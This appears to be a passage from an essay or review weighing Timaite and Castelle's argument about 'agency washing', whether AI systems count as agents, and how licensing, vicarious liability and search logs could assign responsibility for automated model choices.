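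They also warn that companies benefit if the public regards their products as agents, because the blame for a failure may then fall on the software. They call this "agency washing", and argue that granting AI systems legal personhood would enable it. The warning is useful even to readers who reject their theory, because saying "the AI chose the model" can be true of a search and still leave out the people who chose its objective.

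The theory itself is harder to accept. If agency depends on how people treat a thing, a company could make its software an agent by persuading everybody to treat it as one, and nobody could object that the company's claim was false. The theory also overlooks that a cat stalking a bird is doing something whether or not anybody holds her to account. But Timaite and Castelle argue convincingly that facts about how a program works do not settle who must answer for it, because people also have to decide this through custom and law.

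They favour a licensing system, in which a regulator permits software to act within set limits. California, for example, has granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars. They also cite legal scholars who think vicarious liability, by which an employer can be liable for what an employee does, could apply to AI agents, which have no money to pay damages. Neither approach requires a court to decide first whether the software has goals of its own.

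Dividing responsibility among people is often the harder problem. One company may write the search software, another may train the language model that uses it, and a third may choose the objective and deploy the result. Records can help, because a search can log every trial. If somebody asks why the hospital's model has six layers, the engineer can show that this was the most accurate of the 317 configurations the search tried. The log will not record why she thought accuracy was the right measure for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred.
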